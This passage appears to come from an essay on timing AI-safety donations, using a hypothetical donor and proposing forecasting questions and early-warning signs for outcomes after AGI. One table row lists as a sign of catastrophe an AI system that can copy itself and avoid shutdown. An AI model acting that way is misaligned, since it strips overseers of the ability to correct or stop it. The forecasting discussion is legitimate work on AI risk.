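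Ruth's $10 million is 0.6% of the $1.6 billion that the post expects donors to give to AI safety nonprofits in 2026. She can give all of it without noticeably lowering the value of the next grant, so her e stays low. Having less money gives her one advantage as a saver, because the best investments may have room for $10 million but not for $50 billion. That advantage would have to be worth a lot to make up the difference. By the post's figures, computing power during the explosion has to become at least 1.5 times as valuable before she should wait for it.

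### Questions worth asking

Better shares would require better forecasting questions. Metaculus' existing series on the world five years after AGI is a good start, but most of its questions leave out extinction, and each is forecast separately, so nothing ensures that the answers are consistent. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to define what they are forecasting and to answer conditional questions that bear on real choices.

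A workable rule would be to date AGI's arrival to when a majority of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel judges that it exists, although the economic transformation could come later. Forecasters would divide 100% among six answers to the main question, "If AGI arrives by this definition in 2032, which of these happens first within ten years?"

| Answer | What has to be true | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
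| Catastrophe | Humanity has died out, or people can't overrule AI systems on any major decision | An evaluator finds that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown |
| Lock-in | A panel of judges sees no realistic way for the ruling institutions to change | A major power puts AI in command of most of its police or soldiers |
| Success | The largest safety funders have stopped giving because projects need no more money | Safety funders struggle to find useful projects for several years |
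| State takeover | A government runs the leading AI developer and shuts out outsiders, or has seized charitable wealth | A government buys a majority of a leading AI company |
| Monetary transformation | $10 million, after inflation, no longer buys a fixed basket of medicine and research | Sellers of computing power stop accepting the highest bid |
| None of these | Donors can still buy the basket and improve something with it | Health charities keep finding patients as AI output grows |

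Forecasters should also answer for two and five years after arrival, because a plan to spend during the intelligence explosion depends on those early years. Ten years seems long enough for the main question, because Metaculus members' median forecast is that superintelligent AI will arrive 28 months after the first weakly general system, with a range from 8 to 117 months. Since nobody could collect a reward after extinction, the organizers could use reciprocal scoring, as in the 2022 tournament.

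Two more questions would supply R and e: how much a given portfolio will have grown by arrival if the answer is "none of these," and how much good a dollar will then do compared with today. Forecasters should also give the six shares again, assuming that safety donations double before 2029. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that a 20% forecast is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a particular action would change it. Forecasts can also affect the outcome, since an alarming one may attract enough money to prevent what it predicts.

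Early signs need their own forecasts. From 2022 to 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees," a way to find the questions whose answers would most change forecasters' views of AI risk. Some obvious candidates are poor signs. The institute's median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. But some panelists expect such a disaster to lead to protective rules, so it could lower the catastrophe share as easily as raise it.

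A sign is useful only if it could move the residual across the threshold. Suppose forecasters put the chance of some sign before 2029 at 25%, and the residual at 14% if it appears and 42% if it doesn't, so the average is still 35%. With R = 10 and e = 0.5, Ruth should keep saving unless the sign appears, and give the money away if it does. Sarma and colleagues recommend fixing triggers like this in advance. With R = 3, both values are below the 67% threshold, so she has no reason to wait and see whether the sign appears.
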